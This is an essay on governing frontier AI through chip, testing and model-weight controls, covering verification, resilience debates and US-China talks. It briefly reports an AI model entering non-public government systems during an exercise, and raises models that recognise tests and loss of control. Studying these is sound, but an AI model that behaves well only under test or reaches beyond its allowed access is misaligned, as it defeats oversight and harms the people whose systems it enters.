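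Opponents of AI safety laws argue that weights are speech, by analogy with encryption source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this criticism "quite weak". The analogy is imperfect because programmers read source code to learn how something works, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way. Researchers do study weights, however, and the analogy cannot settle how a court would treat them.

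Because the question is open, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights from the start. These might include rules like those in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if they wanted to stop a film. A licensing system for weights that kept its criteria secret and set no deadline would have trouble meeting a similar standard.

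## Capability and harm that arise outside the three controls

Critics of the three controls argue that dangerous capability would spread even if governments could account for the work of every large cluster, every frontier model were tested before its release, and no developer lost or published the weights of a dangerous one. A customer could get more out of an approved model by letting it compute for longer or by building better software around it. An army could train a small model for a single task on a few chips. A researcher could find a way to do with a hundred chips what had taken ten thousand.

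*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls such routes "both less visible to regulators and harder to enforce against". It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. The eight-month halving time given earlier amounts to a factor of about 180 over the same period, which is consistent with Clark's figure.

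These routes differ greatly in how much capability they supply and which control they bypass, so the objection can hold for some routes but not others.

### More from the same model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better underlying model. Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each request. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around the model. Asset gain comes from data, expertise or equipment that the model's developer did not have. Most of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, which is subject to rules on models, but they want to add to those rules rather than replace them.

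Their clearest measurement of inference gain is for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with only 4 billion weights. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting when it used recursive self-aggregation, a technique in which a model writes many solutions and repeatedly combines them into better ones. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-4B takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

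This weakens thresholds based on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that neither the European threshold, the revoked American one nor Britain's emerging rules cover the computing a model does after training. Ansari suggests that a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each problem, though this is an illustration rather than a measurement. The Qwen result is real but more modest. o3-mini was a small model from early 2025, so nobody has shown that extra computing puts frontier capability on a graphics card.

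Returns to extra computing also diminish. The simplest method is to let a model attempt a problem *k* times and keep any answer that passes a check. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, cite a formula that often fits the results:

success rate = exp(−*a* / *k*^*b*).

If a model succeeds in 10% of single attempts, *a* is 2.3. With *b* at an assumed 0.3, the success rate rises to 56% with 100 attempts and 86% with 10,000, so the second hundredfold increase in computing adds less than the first. The method also depends on recognising a correct answer easily. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but testing a biological protocol requires a laboratory. Inference gain is therefore probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biology.

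Systems gain is harder to measure. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Goemans and colleagues don't report how the same model performed without the tools, so the example shows that a system can do something important, but it doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

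Software that catches a model's mistakes should greatly increase the length of the tasks the model can complete. If a model makes a fatal mistake in a fraction *e* of its steps, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps. With mistakes in 1% of steps, that is 69 steps. If the surrounding software runs tests and catches nine mistakes in ten, the same model has an even chance of completing a task of 690 steps. A developer who tested the model without that software would badly underestimate what a customer using it could do.

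Systems gain therefore weakens testing before release much more than it weakens control over access, as long as the model is closed. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate attack software around Anthropic's Claude Code. Because Anthropic ran the model, it could detect and disrupt the campaign. Someone who built the same software around an open-weight model would not face that obstacle.

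Asset gain could be the largest of the three. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Undisclosed software flaws or data on enhanced pathogens might give an attacker a similar gain, and a company testing its model usually has neither. Few actors hold such assets, and most of them are governments. Asset gain is therefore a serious problem for a treaty, because its parties are the most likely to hold these assets, but a minor one for a regulator concerned about criminals.

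Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it, would make the hash recorded when the model was tested out of date almost immediately. The weights of today's models mostly stay fixed between updates.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any software can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so whoever controls those models controls much of the gain. Goemans and colleagues accept this, but reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level, even if the best results still require the best model. Their reply seems right for a danger with a fixed threshold, such as a working attack on a particular kind of network, but it matters less if the worry is the most advanced capability in the world.

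### Watching what users do

Misuse of a model is hard to detect by monitoring its users. *AI as Normal Technology*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password might ask a model to summarise the employee's public posts and then to write a persuasive email. Marketing departments make the same requests every day. Only the attacker's own program, which combines the steps, reveals the purpose, and the model never receives that program.

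A cloud provider has somewhat more information available to it than the model does. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a classifier's warning about dangerous content, combined with an unusual jump in computing use, might justify looking at a customer's logs unless the customer had a known legitimate purpose. But they doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Customers who rent bare chips to run their own models would be especially hard to monitor without reading confidential work.

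Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen use technology already in commercial service, a much better record than for the hardware mechanisms he surveyed earlier. But none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it. The ratings cover models on commercial servers, not copies that people run on their own machines. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

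These tools would help a regulator concerned mainly with ordinary customers of closed models, but they would do almost nothing to verify how a rival government uses its own models.

### Small models built for one job

Specialised models are even harder to control, because some fall well below any threshold and never run on a commercial server. Besides the Ukrainian battlefield models, Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They also point to surveillance software that governments in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America have imported. Such software can help a government identify and suppress dissidents without a language model.

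In biology, the concern is models trained on genetic or protein sequences rather than text. The American order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. The November 2026 export rule applies at 760 chips, but 100 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach the biological threshold in about 29 days. A lower threshold would also cover much harmless medical research, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't indicate whether it designs vaccines or toxins.

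Gupta and Reddie want governments to define AI weaponisation by intention and demonstrated capability, then to test for it with regularly updated benchmarks that cover data and algorithms as well as compute. This would be a better measure of danger than FLOP. But inspectors can't test a model without access to it, and an army has no reason to give foreign inspectors its targeting software. Military models of this kind are among the technologies that, according to Vaynman and Volpe, states hardly ever manage to limit.

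The objection therefore holds for small models, and better enforcement of the three controls would not change that. But its scope is limited. A model that recognises ships can't write software or plan a campaign, and it needs a missile or a drone to do any damage. Governments can regulate the weapon, the sale of surveillance equipment or the laboratory supplies. A large general-purpose model is a different problem because one model may help with all these things.

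### Research on eight chips

Research can undermine controls on compute without producing a dangerous model, since a better training method lowers the compute that everyone else needs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such discoveries take. It lists 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would limiting total operations to the roughly 10²¹ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

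Satellites, electricity meters and export rules will not reveal a project that needs only 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP). Eight H100s at 40% of their top speed can perform that many in less than four days. They draw about 10 kilowatts before cooling, roughly as much as an electric shower, and renting them for that long would cost about $2,100 at $3 per chip per hour. Some important research used much less computation, such as the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. They took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours.

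Barnett's figures exclude failed experiments, later tests on larger models, discoveries that closed developers have kept secret, and post-training, the source of much recent progress. The power of the hardware used for a typical innovation also roughly doubled each year, and at that rate would reach the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Part of that growth may have occurred because researchers use the chips they have, and Barnett acknowledges that they would use less hardware under a strict limit.

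Finding a good idea is also easier than knowing whether it will work at the frontier. Engineers at large companies report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Other ideas, such as the transformer, help large training runs more than small ones. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. A team with eight chips could have found that the transformer was better, but could not have found how much its advantage would grow with scale.

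A government that controlled the large clusters would therefore keep some control over research, because it could deny researchers the tests that separate good ideas from bad ones. It is uncertain how long that control would last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may favour large scale because developers have had ever more compute to use. Researchers cut off from large clusters would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small ones.

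Some people who want an international halt to superintelligence would restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, but does not say exactly which research the ban should cover. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports a halt.

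| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods, monitoring what models work on |
| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping algorithms secret, securing models that can do AI research |

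Inspectors can best exploit the need for scale by checking training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors already watch the large clusters. An undeclared method found there is evidence of forbidden research, even if inspectors never find the group. This fails if the group also has a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

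Scher puts most hope in whistleblowers and intelligence for detecting secret projects. Few people can advance frontier AI, perhaps tens of thousands, and most would obey a law that threatened prison. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also depends on the work needing people, so a ban would be far harder to verify once AI systems can do most of the research.

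Such monitoring would be highly intrusive even if it worked. Inspectors would read researchers' code and plans, and Scher warns that a government could use the same powers for surveillance or to suppress legitimate science.

### Whether the leaders' advantage shrinks

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* presents a model in which the largest developers lose most of their advantage even if they keep outspending everyone else. This result doesn't depend on anyone hiding research or building special software.

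The model starts from a scaling law. A language model's error at predicting text has a floor that no amount of training removes. The part above the floor is

avoidable error = 1,070 / *C*^0.155,

where *C* is effective compute, the operations used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A small developer spends $1,000 on each training run, year after year. The leader starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better algorithms, which multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year, and from better hardware, which multiplies it by 1.4. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the leader's fourteenfold. With these numbers, the formula gives the following.

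| Years from the start | Leader's spending per run | Avoidable error, small developer | Avoidable error, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little more than three years. It then closes because the leader has little error left to remove, even though its budget is by then hundreds of thousands of times larger. *Meek Models* calls the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which regulators can concentrate on a few developers and learn how to handle their models before everyone has similar ones.

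Several assumptions in *Meek Models* could fail. It assumes that small developers get the full benefit of new algorithms, which is doubtful if leading companies keep their methods secret or if the best methods mainly help large training runs. In either case, small developers would catch up more slowly. The paper also assumes that everyone trains on the same fixed body of human text. It says its conclusions are uncertain for models trained on data that models generate, or by reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Since much recent progress has come from post-training, the assumption about data is now probably the weakest.

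In 2026, open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by between three and ten months, depending on the test. This is weaker support for *Meek Models* than it may appear, because the leading open-weight models are large. The success of a model the size of Kimi K3 shows that a well-funded competitor can stay close behind the frontier, but not that a developer with $1,000 can. Epoch AI's finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year is closer to the paper's claim, although a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train.

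The same research group has since revised its conclusion. Fogelson and colleagues show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. If the score has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap must eventually close. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only when the score grows extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The earlier arithmetic about long tasks shows how both can be true at once. Suppose the leader's model fails in 1% of steps and the small developer's in 2%, and that some years later the rates have fallen to 0.01% and 0.1%. The small developer has almost caught up in success per step, where the difference has shrunk from one percentage point to less than a tenth of a point. But it has fallen further behind in the length of task its model can complete. The leader's model can now complete tasks of about 6,900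 steps and the small developer's about 690, compared with 69 and 35 before.

A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so more computing power makes no difference against humans, though it can still decide a game between two chess programs. Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar distinction for dangerous capabilities. Helping a novice through the main steps of making a weapon is a threshold that many models may eventually cross, so limits on compute only delay it. Attacking more targets at once, or adapting faster than a defender, has no obvious maximum, and a developer with more compute may keep its lead for as long as it keeps spending.

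### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if many dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments might do better to prepare for them. They reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, which they define as reducing both the likelihood and the severity of harm from a shock. This means using email filters and safer browsers against phishing, and controlling dangerous materials and equipment against biological weapons. Controlling materials and equipment also stops attackers who never use AI.

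They think non-proliferation can't last, because the methods for building capable models are widely known and costs keep falling. Each fall in cost would require the government to watch more people. They also think that trying to enforce it makes matters worse. A society that relies on keeping a capability scarce has little protection if someone leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. And if only a few companies may offer models, a flaw in one model affects everyone who depends on it, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

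Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites a precedent from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. The essay acknowledges that the early internet is a less reassuring precedent, because fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites before defences improved. It also acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI now, and that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run.

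The biggest weakness of the resilience argument is political, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe it themselves. Resilience needs legislation, money and competent work by thousands of organisations, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They blame weak government for the lack of investment so far and want to reform the government. That would be worth doing anyway, but hospitals need to fix their networks before such reform is complete.

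The main reply in favour of control is that new capabilities appear first in the largest projects. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better algorithms. More people can reach a given level of performance, and everyone, including the leader, can do more with the same budget. The developer with the most compute therefore tends to reach each new capability first. A government that monitors that developer gets a warning and can use the time before others catch up.

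Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the moving frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The frontier stays expensive, while any fixed capability gets cheaper. Stopping a fixed capability from spreading would be like preventing nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough land. Toner would still temporarily delay a capability's spread and improve forecasts of what is coming, because both make the buffer longer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that control becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

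The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time, and Toner accepts that no delay is permanent. They differ more over what happens when the delay ends. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to respond by seeking ever stronger powers, so they want advocates of control to say in advance how far those powers should go.

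The reply depends on new capabilities continuing to appear first at the frontier. Cheap research and better software could change that, but none of the examples so far shows a broad and dangerous new capability appearing first outside a large project. Qwen3-4B caught up with an older model, a leading developer built Big Sleep, and the small military models each do only one task.

Which approach fits therefore varies with the harm.

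| Harm | Main defence | What the three controls add |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and attacks on software | Filters, repairs, better-defended networks | Months in which to make repairs |
| Help with known biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders, vaccines, protective equipment | Useful delay, though some defences take longer to build |
| Small military and surveillance models | Rules on weapons and on surveillance exports | Almost nothing |
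| One state far ahead in a capability with no upper limit | A rival's own AI and defences | Possibly a lasting effect, through access to chips |
| Loss of control over a frontier system | Disputed | Early warning and time for safety work |

People disagree most about the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, and expect many of the defences that work against criminals to work against a misbehaving AI system too. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. If she is right to worry, loss of control is the strongest justification for frontier controls. But a system dangerous enough to escape control represents a fixed level of capability, and a few years later someone with far fewer chips may be able to reach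 it. Controlling the largest projects would then determine who faces the problem first and how long they have to solve it.

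## Combining the controls, and the cost of doing so

Most proposals for governing frontier AI combine controls based on chips, tests and model weights, because each provides something the others lack. For example, a rule might bar wide use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until it passes an agreed test. To check whether a developer or a rival state obeys this rule, a verifier needs to know five facts.

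| The verifier must know | That depends on | Weak point at home | Weak point between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has enough chips for such a run | Sales, factory and location records | Chips rented in other countries | Undeclared chips |
| How much compute went into each model | Knowing about the chips | A large unreleased teacher behind a small model | Measuring a cluster's work accurately enough |
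| Which weights each run produced | An account of the run, with hashes saved during training | Frequent updates | Hardware that one side designed |
| Whether those weights passed the test | Knowing which weights the testers had | Models that recognise a test | The same, plus distrust of the testers |
| Whether anyone widely uses an untested model | Knowing where the servers are and which weights they run | Changes after the test, and published weights | Use inside the government |

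How a developer can cheat depends on which fact the verifier is missing. If the verifier knows where the chips are but not how they were used, the developer can declare one run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations as two unrelated runs of half that size, each too small for the rule to apply. If the verifier has an accurate account of the run but can't link the weights to it, the developer can send testers a less dangerous model than the one the run produced.

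Checking whether a model is widely used also means checking chips, because a service with many users needs servers. But it needs far fewer chips than training does. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so producing 100 billion tokens a day takes 2 × 10²² operations. About 580 H100s could do that at 40% of their top speed. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, and at 10% it would take about 2,300. Training a model at the threshold in 100 days takes 29,000, so inspectors who look only for clusters of that size could miss the service. They would learn of a public service from its customers anyway, so this gap matters mainly for secret models used by soldiers or intelligence analysts.

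The tests are also needed to correct the compute threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose running a broad set of capability tests on new models and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of capability with less compute than before. They don't want tests to replace the threshold, because no test covers a danger nobody has thought of.

When a regulator oversees domestic companies, the first control it cannot verify is the evaluation. It can demand sales records, logs and hashes, and punish a company that forges them, but it cannot use its legal powers to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test. Between rivals, verification fails earlier, at counting chips. The uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled into China is about 45 times the number needed for one training run at the threshold, and even perfect tests would not help with a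 model trained on chips the verifier didn't know about.

The rule would also let an intelligence agency train a model and run a few copies to find flaws in another country's networks, without ever using it widely. A rival might fear this most, so an agreement between rivals would have to apply earlier. Daley's example, in which each state declares any training run above a threshold in advance and lets the other monitor it, suits them better.

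Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends layers of control over training compute, access to models and use of the cloud, on the grounds that an adversary would struggle to get round all three. This is right if the adversary has to get through every layer. If each layer independently stopped 70% of attempts, the three together would stop about 97%. But proof gets harder with each fact a verifier has to establish. A verifier who needs five independent facts, and is 90% sure of each, can be only 59% sure of all five.

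### Three designs for a wider regime

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* starts with rules for companies and builds an international system on top of them. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later need its approval. The largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how their chips are used. To check these reports, an auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. From a late answer, the auditor would learn only that the chip was busy, possibly with an undeclared training run. (A chip serving customers would presumably be late too, so the method seems best suited to chips declared idle.) Regulators could eventually block a model's release until independent tests satisfied them.

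An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. Belfield thinks chips suit such a scheme better than nuclear materials do. Each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

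This plan addresses every row of the table and penalizes states that stay out. The penalty works only on states that need to import chips. The United States has little to fear from it, since American companies design most of the chips, and China will have less to fear as Huawei's output grows. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train across scattered sites, and both are happening to some extent.

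Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Compute Pause Button" would stop all training above a threshold instead of testing the resulting models. It relies on limits on chip production, a global registry of chips, and caps built into the hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare it to income tax, where employers withhold most of the tax in advance and audits later find people who underpaid. Such a pause requires establishing fewer facts, because nobody has to agree on a release test or trace the weights of an approved model. But it depends entirely on finding the chips and knowing what they were used for. A draft agreement that Scher and others published in 2025 aims to halt the development of superintelligence altogether. A lasting halt would probably have to limit research too.

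The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, asks for much less at first. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. IFP examined their case and made 23 recommendations, most of which the United States could begin without a treaty. It warns that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing if governments cannot verify narrower limits.

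IFP cites an optimistic count of barely 50 people in the world working on technical verification. It wants a consortium of government and industry to provide test hardware, grants and prizes. In the most promising of its competitions, each team would run real AI work on a small cluster and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected, or for proving that another team had broken one. Each cluster might draw less than a megawatt, enough for fewer than 800 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip. That is small compared with a frontier cluster, but published tests of verification have used at most eight chips, and few have involved opponents with money at stake.

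The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. Power sensors, signed statements from chips and re-runs of sampled work may each succeed in a laboratory but interfere with one another or cost too much in a working data centre. The pilot would combine them in one design, show that it can run frontier workloads at a reasonable cost, and let intelligence agencies look for ways to evade it. IFP expects a complete prototype to take a series of pilots. RAND estimates that a proof of concept for a different kind of facility, a data centre built to protect model weights, would cost $37 million to $50 million, which is a very rough guide to the cost of a verifiable one.

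A successful pilot would show that a willing owner can prove what its declared chips are doing, but not that the owner has no undeclared chips. That is why IFP separately asks American intelligence agencies to track foreign compute.

| | What it would forbid | What someone must verify | Why a state might join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Advanced chip sales to states without certified regulation | Each national system, and where the chips go | To keep buying chips |
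| Compute Pause Button | Any training run above a cap | Chip production, and every large cluster in the world | Fear of losing control of AI |
| IFP's plan | Nothing yet | Mock agreements, then the work of a pilot data centre | No state has to |

IFP's plan is the most realistic of the three because it would produce evidence before anyone has to rely on it, but it is also the only one that restrains nobody in the meantime.

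### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to any limit on it that an inspector could check. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

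Both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

The channel would be useful for accidents that look like attacks. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to guess whether the intrusion was deliberate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents count or what should happen after an alert. Governments can also choose not to send an alert, so the lack of one doesn't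 prove that no incident occurred.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the step closest to the rule at the start of the section, which requires a test both governments agree on. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention such an exchange.

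When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for coordination on AI safety. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be extremely hard to verify, because nobody watching a missile can tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved the software's suggestion. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

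### Why a rival might accept inspection, and why it might wait

When asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, use the term "assurance dilemma" for this fear of being the only one to hold back. Verification would remove that fear, but it can't make a state want an agreement.

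Daley thinks rivals are most likely to accept monitoring that warns each of them what the other is doing without capping anyone's capability. Both must expect to keep developing AI, not expect a small lead to last, and care more about avoiding an emergency race to catch up than about concealment. A state that is behind would then welcome the warning, but one that expects its lead to become decisive would not.

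How quickly inspectors must find a secret programme depends on whether retaliation can undo its gains. Suppose the programme begins at the start of a two-year agreement and gains a state one unit of advantage a month until inspectors find it, after which retaliation removes one unit a month until the agreement ends. The state comes out ahead only if discovery takes more than twelve months. But if a single finished model would give the state a lead that retaliation couldn't undo, inspectors have to find the training run before it ends, which gives them 100 days in the earlier example.

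Both governments also have reasons to wait. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China and is about eight months ahead in capability. An equal cap on training runs would restrict the United States more, because it could otherwise carry out larger runs. A cap proportional to each country's current compute would write China's disadvantage into a treaty. Both can hope for better terms later, China once Huawei makes more chips and the United States after it tightens export controls.

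IFP recommends both negotiating with China and extending the American lead, partly to gain leverage. It thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. A longer lead may provide leverage, but by Daley's reasoning it would also give the United States less reason to accept monitoring, and China might well conclude that the talks were meant to keep it behind.

Fear of espionage gives both sides another reason to refuse. A rival could also store the inspection data and analyse it years later with better AI systems. Daley's answer is to make monitoring "filterable", so that the inspected state can check what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. IFP mentions a more ambitious idea, an AI inspector that reads the secret records, reports only whether the state broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which is hard when one of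 them probably built it. Daley says it is still conjecture that frontier computing can be monitored in a filterable way against a hostile state.

Smaller countries might accept a different bargain. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest subsidised access to the best models for states that agree not to develop their own. That could appeal to a country with no prospect of a frontier programme, but China already has one and would be giving up much more.

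### What the controls cost

A system that combines all three controls gives the same officials influence over who can buy chips, which models reach the public and who may use them. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, that influence extends to banks, newspapers, laboratories and political campaigns.

Combining the controls can also strengthen the companies they regulate. The example rule blocks wide use of an untested model but lets its developer use it internally while awaiting approval. IFP warns that a growing gap between a company's internal models and the public's could concentrate economic power in that company, or give it an advantage in cyber operations or persuasion. A slow test would widen the gap. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use. These reports would inform the government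 but would not reduce the company's advantage.

A more ordinary risk is that trade secrets leak. Under Belfield's plan, a developer might have to describe a model's expected abilities, its security and its test plans to outside assessors before training begins, and that information would be very valuable to competitors. IFP considers the problem manageable for general facts about AI progress, which it thinks the leading companies mostly know already, but it would keep some recent breakthroughs out of public reports.

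Controls leave other countries dependent on a government they didn't elect. Chatham House points out that American and Chinese companies own most AI infrastructure, so controls last only as long as the American or Chinese government wants them to. American policy has also been inconsistent, with the Trump administration relaxing controls on the H200 chip while Congress pushed for tighter ones. Any Canadian hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it in June, and the Canadian government had no say. Chatham House expects such unpredictability to encourage countries to build their own AI systems, which would protect them from suddenly losing access but would also increase the number of sites that future inspectors would have to visit.

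### The unpublished framework as a test case

The US government's framework for reviewing frontier models before release is officially voluntary, but it shows how these costs arise even without a formal licence. The government is withholding the text and says that it need not broadcast everything and that an exemption for classified information applies. These reasons don't explain why the public can't read the procedure.

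The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, describes what an administration could do under such secrecy. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and leave out the Democrats. It could delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release.

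These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank offers no evidence that any has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But an outsider can't tell a fair decision from a corrupt one without knowing the standard, the partners or the reasons.

### Limits on the controllers

The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A clear, limited power would be better than the present arrangement, in which officials use export law and informal pressure to get much the same result.

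Whether such limits work depends on the details. A court that takes a year to rule is little help to a company whose model will be out of date in six months. The government lifted the Fable order a week after a customer sued, sooner than most courts could decide a case. Judges would need a short deadline and access to the secret evidence. An override by Congress would be difficult because the president could veto an ordinary bill to lift the restriction, and Congress would then need two thirds of both houses. If the restriction expired unless Congress voted to renew it, those who want to keep it would have to win the vote.

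Published criteria should include the evidence that can justify a delay. For the parts that have to stay secret, Daley suggests a model from arms control, in which a panel with security clearance examines the protected methods and publishes its conclusions with their margin of uncertainty. Such a panel could also check whether officials held two competing companies to the same score.

The main proposal for controls between states is to require several parties to approve any change to the rules. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse apply this to FlexHEG, a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and could block forbidden work. Anyone able to update the processor's rules could switch off a country's data centres, so under their proposal it would accept an update only if a quorum of authorised parties had signed it.

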